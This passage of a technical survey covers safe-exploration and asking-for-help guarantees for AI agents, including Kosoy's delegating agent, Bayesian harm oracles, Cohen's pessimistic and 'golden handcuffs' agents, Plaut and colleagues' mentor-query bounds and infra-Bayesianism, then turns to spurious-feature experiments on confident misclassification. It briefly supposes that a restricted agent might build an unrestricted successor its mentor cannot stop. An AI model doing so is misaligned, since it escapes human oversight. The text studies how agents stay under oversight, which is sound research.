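Kosoy's agent considers a finite number *N* of hypotheses, each a joint guess about how the world responds to actions and how the advisor (her term for the mentor) behaves. The advisor must be "sane": it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and it takes a long-term optimal action with at least some minimum probability. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold *η*. At intervals it samples one of the remaining hypotheses and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates to the advisor.

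In the trap example, the agent delegates the first step, sees the advisor choose *a*, and rules out the world in which *a* is the trap. From then on it can choose *a* by itself.

Kosoy bounds the agent's regret, which is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. If the agent plans over a horizon 16 times longer, the bound on average regret halves and the bound on the number of delegations doubles. Both bounds require the true pair of world and advisor to be one of the *N* hypotheses. Adding hypotheses can make this more likely, but it also raises the regret bound, which grows slightly faster than *N*^1.5.

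Suppose instead that *a* is safe 1,000 times and then becomes a trap, which neither of the agent's two hypotheses allows for. After the first delegation, the agent assigns probability 1 to the hypothesis that *a* is always safe, so it never asks the advisor again. On the fatal step it chooses *a*, although the advisor would have switched. This is a deference failure caused by misspecification. The check before each action does not help, because it uses only the remaining hypothesis.

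### A Bayesian check on proposed actions

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate system that estimates the risk of harm from an action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The paper illustrates the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The majority may outvote that member, but if the committee always adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, it cannot estimate less harm than the correct member does.

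In their general version, the system keeps each theory whose posterior weight is at least a fraction *α* of the total weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If *α* is below *δ* times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true theory always stays in the set. While it stays, the highest estimate of harm in the set is never below the true probability. The proof, like Cohen and Hutter's, relies on the true theory's weight being unlikely to fall very far. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01 and the tolerated failure rate *δ* is 1%, *α* must be below 0.0001, but if its prior weight is 0, no *α* is small enough for the guarantee to apply.

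Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent with ten possible actions. Each action gave a noisy reward, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. The true theory was always one of the 1,024 that the system considered, so realizability held. Even so, the method was hard to tune. When *α* was close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When *α* was large, it usually underestimated the harm of dangerous actions. Intermediate settings did about as well as averaging the theories' estimates. In this test, a 99% guarantee requires *α* below about 0.00001, and there is no guarantee when *α* is above about 0.001.

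They list the need for a complete and correct theory as an open problem. One possible solution is to derive bounds from partial explanations, much as a person might imagine how a plan could go wrong without modelling the whole world.

### How a missing hypothesis produces confident errors

A simple learner that watches coin flips shows what can happen without realizability. The learner assumes that each flip is independent and has the same unknown chance of landing heads, with every value equally likely at the start. After *h* heads in *N* flips, it predicts heads on the next flip with probability (*h* + 1)/(*N* + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin behaves as assumed, this probability converges to the right value. If heads and tails alternate, the assumption is false, but the result is tolerable because the probability settles at 1/2, the closest approximation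 the learner's hypotheses allow.

Now suppose the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of nearly 2/3 to the outcome that never occurs in the next run. After 1,023 flips it has seen 682 tails and 341 heads, and the next 1,024 flips will all be heads. It puts the chance that the next ten flips are all heads at about 1 in 54,000. After those ten heads, it still gives tails the higher probability for another 331 flips. More experience makes this worse, because each mistaken stretch is about twice as long as the one before.

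The learner's epistemic uncertainty does not reveal the error. After 1,023 flips, it is 95% sure that the chance of tails lies between about 0.64 and 0.70. Pessimism would not help either if the agent considered only these hypotheses, because the worst case among its models would still be much better than the truth. With *β* = 0.9999999, its set would include chances of tails from roughly 0.59 to 0.74, and every hypothesis in it would give ten heads in a row a chance of less than 1 in 5,000.

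Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews the general theory for statistical models. Under regularity conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model still narrows as data accumulates, around the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the true distribution by a standard measure of distance. But the width of the posterior no longer reflects how far the estimate is likely to be from this value. Suppose a model assumes that measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 when the true figure is 3. Its 95% interval for the mean then contains the true mean only about 49% of the time, whether there are 100 measurements or a million. Jewson notes that more data reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally does not fix a misspecified model.

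Errors in the model can also affect some answers more than others. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates the speed of seismic waves underground but assumes the wrong sensor positions. The standard posterior was overconfident near the sensors, where one might expect the estimates to be most reliable. The researchers compared it with a second posterior designed to predict well even when the model is wrong. The two almost matched when the model assumed the right sensor positions and differed clearly when it assumed the wrong ones, so a disagreement between them can serve as a warning.

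Passing such a test does not establish realizability. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unknown Unknowns*, a review of the problem in physics, that a model can reproduce all the available observations through the wrong mechanism. No diagnostic can therefore confirm that a model is correctly specified. This matters for an agent as soon as it takes an action that would have different outcomes under the model's mechanism and the true one.

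### Whether a large enough collection solves the problem

A countable collection can include every world-model whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and Cohen and Hutter argue that this is broad enough to make the assumption "innocuous". The collection would include both the independent coin and the doubling runs. It would also include the real world, with a small but positive weight, if the real world follows laws that a computer could in principle simulate.

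Such an agent is impractical to run. Cohen and Hutter say that theirs is tractable only when the collection of models is very simple, which is when realizability is least plausible. They hope that approximations will preserve the results in practice. Neural networks are flexible and trainable, but *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) describes a trade-off between collections that are too restrictive, which can produce "confidently wrong" predictions, and more flexible ones, in which many different functions may fit the training data perfectly. An approximation that finds only some of those functions might leave out the true one, or the disastrous one that the safety proof relies on.

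A logical difficulty also arises if the world contains the agent. To predict that world exactly, the agent would have to predict its own calculations, including the prediction it is making. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable worlds, is harder to compute than any world it considers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that if AIXI models its own actions as part of the history, a process outside its hypotheses generates that history. Realizability then fails even with unlimited computing power. The same problem arises when the world contains another agent of the same kind.

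Some idealised agents can have a correct hypothesis about a world that contains them. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) construct a collection of strategies that includes every computable one and also the best responses of agents who reason about that collection. They use a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as the rest of the world. But a program can only approach the oracle's answers over time, and there is no way to compute how close it is. Wyeth and Hutter consider the need for unbounded computation a serious limitation. A physical robot has less memory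 than the world it is part of, so it must use a simplified model. Some simplifications are as harmless as using a fair-coin model to predict alternating flips, but the agent may not be able to tell which ones are. One response is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning whose hypotheses can describe the world only in part.

### A safety bound that depends less on the true world

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a successor to the pessimistic agent that relies less on realizability. True rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large loss, −*L*, possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It maximises expected value over its models, but hands control to a mentor whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below. To learn, it also lets a mentor act at random times,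 less and less often. Unlike the 2020 results, the paper's results include a rate. The number of the first *T* steps at which the agent's policy is clearly worse than its best mentor's grows more slowly than *T* raised to any power above 2/3.

They assume throughout that the true world has positive prior weight, but their proof of safety never uses this. It relies on a prior broad enough to include, alongside each world-model, versions in which a short program watches the history and triggers the loss when some condition is met. Let *K*(*E*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises *E*. If *L* is at least 2 to the power *K*(*E*) + *C*, where *C* is a fixed constant, the agent never causes *E* before a mentor does. The true world's weight matters instead for performance and for how often the agent needs help. The expected number of steps on which low expected value triggers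 a request is at most

*L*/(1 − *γ*) · ln(1/*w*(*μ*))

where *γ* is the discount factor, the rate at which future rewards lose importance. If *w*(*μ*) = 0, there is no limit on these requests, but the safety result still holds.

Protecting against an event that is hard to describe may take a very large number of requests for help. If we ignore the constant *C*, an event that takes 20 bits to recognise requires an *L* of about a million. With *γ* = 0.99 and *w*(*μ*) = 0.01, the bound then allows about 480 million requests. An event that takes 100 bits requires an *L* of about 10³⁰.

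Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent is not computable and that it avoids both beneficial and harmful novelty. It might also build a successor without these restrictions, which the mentor might be unable to stop. The guarantee does not cover harm from familiar actions, such as serving red round berries after they have become poisonous.

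## Guarantees that do not assume a true world-model

An agent can avoid disaster without a model of the world if it has a mentor and a reliable way to tell when the mentor's earlier advice still applies. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove a guarantee of this kind in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent, unlike the pessimistic agent, has no prior over worlds.

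In each of *T* rounds, the agent sees an input *x* and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who follows a fixed policy *π* and shows the agent the action *π*(*x*). The payoff *μ*(*x*, *y*) of an action *y* is the probability of no catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs over all rounds is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes payoffs, because in practice one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

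Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Learning theorists usually require only that the average regret per round fall to zero, which is too weak here. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk in every round does well on average, but its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 37%. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as *T* grows.

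### How advice transfers between nearby inputs

The agent has to reuse old advice on new inputs, so something must limit the harm when that advice is wrong. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. There is a constant *L* such that, for all inputs *x* and *x*′,

|*μ*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *π*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖

Both terms on the left are payoffs in situation *x*. The first is for the mentor's action in *x*, and the second is for the action the mentor would take in *x*′. Using the mentor's action for *x*′ in *x* therefore lowers the payoff by at most *L* times the distance between the two inputs. The mentor may act quite differently in two nearby situations, provided that using the action for one in the other does little harm.

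This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than *T*, the worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, an agent that does not keep asking is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a small risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to a peak in the middle. Learning the safe action in one section gives no information about the others. With *L* = 1, 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, the agent asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there. The wrong action's risk is never above 1 in 20,000 and averages 1 in 40,000. But the agent takes that action about 450,000 times, so the agent's chance of surviving every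 round is about 1 in 77,000.

Under local generalization, the risk falls as the sections narrow, so the number of sections matters. With a million sections, even an agent that chose wrongly every time would have at least a 61% chance of surviving. The proof therefore uses more sections than questions but fewer than rounds.

### When the agent asks

The mentor in that proof can follow an arbitrarily complicated policy. The positive result instead requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs to which policies in the class can assign every combination of two actions. The class of policies "order a biopsy if the spot is larger than some cutoff" has a VC dimension of 1.

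A finite VC dimension is enough for the guarantee only if the inputs do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. If the class meets a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension, the guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs freely. The Littlestone dimension limits how many mistakes the adversary can force on a learner that sees every right answer.

The agent's algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class. In randomly chosen rounds, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy whose action differs from the mentor's answer. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and proposes that policy's action.

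The second part checks the proposal without using the agent's confidence in it. It finds the stored input nearest to the current one among those the mentor answered with the same action. If the distance between the two inputs exceeds a set limit, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. The first part keeps mistakes rare, and the second bounds the loss from each one, since the loss from a borrowed action is at most *L* times the limit.

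If the inputs have *n* dimensions, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), and the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Both regret and the rate of asking therefore go to zero as *T* grows.

### Mistakes that change what comes next

In that model, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead lets actions determine which situations arise next, with no resets. Regret is now the difference between the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point and the agent's total reward. An agent that enters a permanently bad state falls further behind the mentor at every step.

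The assumption about advice now also covers its consequences. From any state *s*, the mentor's action for *s* and the mentor's action for *s*′ must lead to next-state probabilities that differ by at most *L* times the distance between *s* and *s*′. The proof then shows that if the total regret for avoiding catastrophe, measured as a sum of payoffs instead of a product, is at most *R*, the regret in reward is at most (*T* + 1)*R*. When *R* goes to zero, so does the average loss of reward per step.

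This result covers infinitely many states, whereas Kosoy's bound for her delegating agent assumes a finite number. But learning can be extremely slow. The bounds on regret and on questions both grow roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), so halving the bound on the rate of asking takes 2²ⁿ⁺² times as many steps, which is 16 times as many with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large *n* and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve them.

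### Two patients who look alike to the agent

Suppose an agent reads X-rays and either discharges the patient or orders a biopsy. It compares cases by spot size alone and treats two cases as similar if their spots differ by no more than 0.2 mm. A doctor once told it to discharge a patient with a smooth 3.0 mm spot. The next patient has a 3.1 mm spot with a ragged edge, for which the doctor would order a biopsy.

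The agent's current policy proposes discharge. The nearest case in which the doctor chose discharge is only 0.1 mm away, so unless this patient is randomly chosen for a question, the agent discharges them without asking, which is a deference failure.

Suppose discharge carries a 30% risk of irreparable harm and a biopsy 0.1%. The payoffs then differ by 0.299 over a distance of 0.1 mm, so *L* must be at least 2.99 per millimetre, which makes the guarantee weak. If the ragged spot also measured exactly 3.0 mm, the distance would be zero and no value of *L* would satisfy the assumption. With the edge also recorded, as 0 for smooth and 1 for ragged, the original two patients are about 1.005 apart, and the agent asks.

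Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps for spots over 3 mm. They reply that a better encoding would not treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as similar, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the encoding itself. But the distances must be right, a requirement they compare to having a perfect novelty detector, which they describe as a major open problem. A network whose features merge cats and dogs, like the one Li and colleagues tested, would give the wrong distances.

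### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism lets hypotheses about the world be incomplete, and it doesn't need a distance between situations. Diffractor and Vanessa argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, a series begun in 2020 on the forum LessWrong, that an agent too small to model its world exactly can still learn properties of it, such as "every other bit is a 0". Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the set contains the real distribution. The agent judges each plan by its worst case over the set.

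A useful hypothesis has to be broad enough to be true but specific enough to support a guarantee. For the earlier coin, whose runs of heads and tails keep doubling in length, it is true that the chance of heads on each flip is between 0 and 1, but that guarantees nothing to someone betting on the next flip.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) makes this precise. A model *M* assigns to each action *a* a closed convex set *M*(*a*) of distributions over outcomes. (Convex means that any mixture of distributions in the set is also in the set.) The environment is consistent with *M* if, whatever has happened so far, the outcome of *a* follows some distribution in *M*(*a*). That distribution may differ each time and may depend on the agent's past behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot can predict objects with ordinary probabilities but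 can only give a range of possibilities for people.

The value of an action under *M* is its lowest expected reward over *M*(*a*). Over *T* rounds, regret is

*T* · max over *a* of (lowest expected reward over *M*(*a*)) − (the agent's expected total reward)

in the worst environment consistent with *M*. Comparing the agent with the best action in hindsight would be more demanding, but they point to earlier work in which that kind of regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

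### The 2025 regret bounds

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm estimates the environment with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis bets against the market's forecast, and an additional bettor profits when the forecast overestimates rewards. The odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so none can keep winning. This limits how far the forecast can be from a true hypothesis and how optimistic it can be. With 1,000 hypotheses and 99% confidence, the accumulated error (a sum of squared distances between distributions) is at most about 12, regardless of the number of rounds.

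The algorithm then chooses actions that either earn close to the guaranteed reward or help distinguish the remaining hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy define a coefficient that measures how much reward an agent can still lose under hypotheses it cannot yet distinguish from its forecast. If this coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of the required precision, and good enough forecasts are possible, average regret falls to zero at a power-law rate. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm achieves such a rate.

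They apply the theory to two problems. In robust linear bandits, where each hypothesis corresponds to a point in a *Z*-dimensional space, regret grows roughly as *Z*√*T*, compared with *Z*²√*T* in Kosoy's earlier bound. The second problem has *T* episodes of *H* steps, with *S* states and *A* actions. Its regret is about *H*√(*S*³*AT*), while the best earlier bound was about *H*²(*SA*)^(1/3)*T*^(2/3). One factor of *H* in the earlier bound comes from a looser assumption about rewards. Ignoring that factor and the constants, the new bound is lower only after about *S*⁷*A* episodes, or 40 million for 10 states and 4 actions. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

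These bounds do not solve the problem of traps, because they apply to settings where each episode starts afresh and no mistake is permanent. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be an ordinary world-model, with one distribution for each action, so both worlds in Kosoy's trap example are allowed hypotheses. Without a mentor, an infra-Bayesian agent therefore cannot be safe in both worlds either.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

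*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agents of this kind. In one test, a slot machine has two arms. The probability of a payout is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2, and an unknown process picks both probabilities anew at each step. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would not switch even if arm 1 kept paying more, so this test involves no learning. A Bayesian agent certain of the wrong probabilities can choose arm 1 and average as little as 0.3, though Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that one with a uniform prior would choose arm 2.

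Another test is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing $1. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it again had nothing to learn.

The trap experiment is more relevant to confident errors. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also sometimes gives a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and prepares for the worse case, but it uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is the 0.7 arm.

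| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always take the action with the highest expected reward. Thompson sampling instead picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts on it. This did little to help the agent with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

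The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian agent with the right prior and did far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a median regret of 39.6, equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times with a regret of 0.4 per pull.

However, the agent's hypotheses included both safe and risky worlds, so the experiment tests what happens when the true world has too little weight. It does not test the case that originally motivated infra-Bayesianism, in which the true world is missing from the hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent handles only problems without changing states and small sets of hypotheses, and that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

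### The objection that the guarantees are weak

Critics on LessWrong argue that an agent can satisfy an infra-Bayesian regret bound and still behave foolishly when the world turns out better than the worst case its hypotheses allow. In their example, an agent knows that a hot stove burns its hand. Suppose touching the stove reduces its reward by 0.1 a day, and its only hypothesis about everything else is that it yields between 0.2 and 0.9 a day. The agent can guarantee itself 0.2 a day by not touching the stove.

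Suppose the agent touches the stove whenever its total reward so far exceeds the guaranteed total by at least 0.1. Each touch reduces the surplus by at most 0.1, so in any environment the hypothesis allows, the agent's total never falls below the guarantee and its regret is never above zero. But if doing anything else actually yields 0.6 a day, the agent touches the stove every day from the second day on.

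A narrower true hypothesis would rule this out. If the agent also considered the hypothesis that everything else yields at least 0.55 a day, touching the stove daily would earn only 0.5 and so incur regret. Appel and Kosoy stress the advantage that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis does about as well as the most optimistic true one guarantees. The critics accept that this improves on classical guarantees, but doubt that a manageable set of hypotheses can account for enough of the good things that might happen.

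One forum commenter replied that a natural algorithm would follow the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, and so would touch the stove only if a plausible hypothesis recommended it. That is a reasonable expectation about algorithms people would actually build, but the regret bound itself still allows the behaviour. Nobody in the exchange offered a stronger criterion that rules it out.

### What replaces the true world-model

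Plaut and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent's hypotheses include the true world. They assume instead that the mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class, and that the agent can measure a distance over which the mentor's advice transfers safely. In the berry example, that distance has to separate red oval berries from red round ones.

Infra-Bayesianism assumes that at least one hypothesis contains the truth and is narrow enough to guarantee a good outcome, but it doesn't assume that any hypothesis describes the world exactly. Its regret bounds also require that mistakes be recoverable. In the berry example, the agent needs a hypothesis that leaves open whether the red oval berries are poisonous.

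## Experiments with misleading features in training data

In the berry example, the classifier used colour although shape predicted the label equally well in the training data. To find out whether real networks do the same, researchers add a spurious feature to training images and control how often it appears with the label. They can then compare networks whose training data differ only in the strength of this correlation.

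### Waterbirds and CelebA

The best-known dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, made by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto water or land scenes from another. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) describes the usual training set, in which the background matches the bird in 95% of images. Experimenters can change this share, *r*. At *r* = 0.5, the background gives no information about the bird. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) used a version with *r* = 0.9, in which 480 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against the wrong background.

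CelebA is a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photos. The usual task is to classify hair colour, and the spurious feature is gender, because most of the blond people in the photos are women. This correlation occurs naturally in the data, and researchers can only strengthen or weaken it by choosing which photos to use.

These datasets support two tests. The first uses images from a known class, such as a waterbird on land, which the network can classify correctly from the bird itself. The second uses images that belong to neither class, such as a boat on water, so any label is wrong and the system should defer.

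### Why training picks up the background

In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label, so a classifier could ignore the background. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains why classifiers trained in the ordinary way still use it. The paper studies deliberately easy tasks, in which a reliable feature determines the label perfectly and the spurious feature takes only two values.

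Their proofs concern linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest overall weights that still gives every training image a score of at least 1 in favour of the right label. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that these weights grow with the number of training images, perhaps because larger sets contain more difficult cases. A classifier that ignores the background needs weights large enough for the whole training set. One that uses the background to classify most images needs the bird's features only for the few mismatched images, so its weights can be much smaller. They call this difference a geometric skew.

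Let *ρ* be the size of the weights needed for the mismatched images alone, divided by the size needed for all images. If the background is coded as +1 or −1, its weight *w* satisfies

1 − 2√*ρ* ≤ *w* ≤ 1/*ρ* − 1

If *ρ* = 0.04, *w* is at least 0.6, so switching the background lowers an image's score by at least 1.2. An image that scored exactly 1 then falls below zero and gets the wrong label. If *ρ* = 0.9 and there are many mismatched images, *w* is at most 0.11, and the same switch lowers the score by at most 0.22.

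A statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose the bird signal and the background are both coded as +1 or −1, the bird signal always matches the label, and the background matches it in 90% of images. The max-margin classifier ignores the background. But gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps, starts by changing each weight in proportion to how well its feature matches the label. This match is 1 for the bird signal and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the background. The background's relative influence then shrinks only as 1/ln *t* with the number of steps *t*, so halving the influence left after 1,000 steps takes a million steps in total.

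Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with it reversed, then repeated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. The repeats contained no new images, so they could not create a geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set.

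Accuracy can also drop for reasons other than these two skews. In another test, most training photos of cats and dogs had a blue tint and the rest had a green one. The tint had no link to the animal, but a network's accuracy dropped by at least 20% when all the test photos were green.

### Confidence on known classes with the feature reversed

The deferral rule would catch these mistakes if networks were unsure about them. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets. They divided each into groups by label and spurious feature, and raised the deferral threshold step by step. Average accuracy on the accepted cases rose in all five.

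The group with the lowest accuracy fared differently. In CelebA, its accuracy fell as the threshold rose, so within that group the network was wrong more often when it was more confident. In Waterbirds, the group's accuracy rose slightly and then fell, and results were also mixed on online comments and chest X-rays. In the fifth dataset, the network has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accepting only the most confident half of its answers raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while raising the next worst group's from 77% to 95%.

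Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the confidence score, made negative when the prediction is wrong. They measure confidence as *c* = ½ log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network gives its chosen label. At a threshold *τ*, the system accepts correct predictions with margins of at least *τ* and wrong ones with margins of at most −*τ*. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions including the normal distribution, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and reduces it if accuracy starts below 50%.

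For example, suppose the margins of two groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 1.5 and −0.5.

| Lowest accepted probability | Accuracy in the first group | Accuracy in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no deferral) | 93% | 31% |
| 0.88 | 99% | 18% |
| 0.98 | over 99.9% | 9% |

If the second group is small, the average improves and hides the damage.

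Even where deferral helped the worst group, it helped the others more. Jones and colleagues compared each system with an imaginary one that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse on the worst group than the imaginary ones. Results were similar with another confidence score, which measures how much the answers vary when random parts of the network are switched off.

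### Unknown objects against familiar backgrounds

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained 18-layer networks on Waterbirds and showed them land and water scenes without birds. The detector used the energy score, a novelty score computed from the network's raw outputs. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 59.89% of the empty scenes at *r* = 0.5, 74.22% at *r* = 0.7 and 74.39% at *r* = 0.9. For ordinary novelties, such as pictures of house numbers, the average acceptance rate rose from about 19% at *r* = 0.5 to 51% at *r* = 0.9.

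The networks classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds. In CelebA, Ming and colleagues used grey hair as the label, and 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men. The networks labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired. The spurious feature therefore largely determined the label when the reliable one was missing.

The effect of the correlation on detection is less certain. Ming and colleagues trained four networks at each setting, and results varied so much between them that the rise from 60% to 74% is less than twice its standard error. The trend was clearer with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where the share the detector accepted rose from 5% to 30%. But in Waterbirds the detector accepted about 60% of empty scenes even when the background was useless for predicting the bird, so most of the failure does not depend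 on the planted correlation.

Some scores use the network's internal features instead of its outputs. The Mahalanobis score fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest class, adjusted for the features' spread. The Gram score checks whether features occur together as they do in training images. Ming and colleagues compared these two scores with output-based scores at *r* = 0.7 for Waterbirds and about 0.8 for CelebA. The table gives the percentage of novel images that each score failed to flag (FPR95).

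| Score | Waterbirds: empty scenes | Waterbirds: ordinary novelties | CelebA: bald men | CelebA: ordinary novelties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 74.68 | 47.53 | 83.70 | 22.60 |
| Energy | 74.22 | 37.35 | 71.28 | 13.94 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.35 | 0.80 | 78.75 | 2.33 |
| Gram | 58.25 | 0.65 | 81.21 | 3.11 |

The feature-based scores detected ordinary novelties almost perfectly but missed most of the images that shared the spurious feature, so a test with only ordinary novelties would have made them look safe.

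### How a background can produce any level of confidence

Ming and colleagues also prove that an unknown object can receive any chosen confidence. They assume normally distributed features and a classifier that adds the evidence from the bird to the evidence from the background. An unknown object provides no evidence for either bird, so only the background counts. Let *z* be the strength of the water signal and *η* the share of waterbirds in training. The classifier then gives "waterbird" the probability

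*σ*(2*βz* + log(*η*/(1 − *η*)))

where *β* measures how strongly the background predicts the label, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For any confidence *c* between 0 and 1, some value of *z* produces exactly *c*.

Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common, *β* = 1, and *z* has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in waterbird images. The classifier then labels a boat on typical water a waterbird with 88% confidence. Its confidence reaches 99% at *z* = 2.3, and about one waterbird image in ten has a background value at least that high. The proof shows only that such inputs exist, not how common they are. It applies to the classifier's confidence but not to distance-based scores.

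The classifier in the proof also uses the background in a way that works equally well in every training environment. This is possible when there are at least as many background features as environments. Training methods that look for rules that hold across environments can therefore produce a classifier that relies on the background.

### Whether ensembles share the shortcut

If different networks learned different features, their disagreement could serve as a warning. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) tested this in *Trust Me, I Know the Way* with ensembles of three networks. The networks learned to sort the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes, and a colour in the image indicated the class. The researchers then tested the networks on zeros, which were not in the training data.

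When the colour covered the whole image and matched the class in at least 95% of training images, the networks gave confident but conflicting answers to most of the zeros. Without planted colour, the networks fully disagreed on few zeros. A strong shortcut can therefore make an ensemble's disagreement a clearer warning. However, the zeros were uncoloured, so the networks could not use the feature they had relied on. A coloured zero would more closely match the example of the boat on water.

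When the shortcut was a single coloured pixel that always matched the class, the networks also came to agree on the zeros again as training continued, so the warning from their disagreement faded.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) reports that when several features matched the label perfectly, all the networks in an ordinary ensemble relied only on the easiest one, which was colour, ethnicity or pale skin, depending on the dataset. The researchers then used an image generator to produce new combinations of the features and trained the networks to give different answers on them, which led some networks to use other features. The generator had been trained only on images in which the features occurred together, so the method needed no real examples of the new combinations. In the berry example, the method might generate images of red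 oval berries and train the networks to disagree about whether they are edible. The system could then use such disagreement as a signal to consult the botanist.

### Training against the spurious feature

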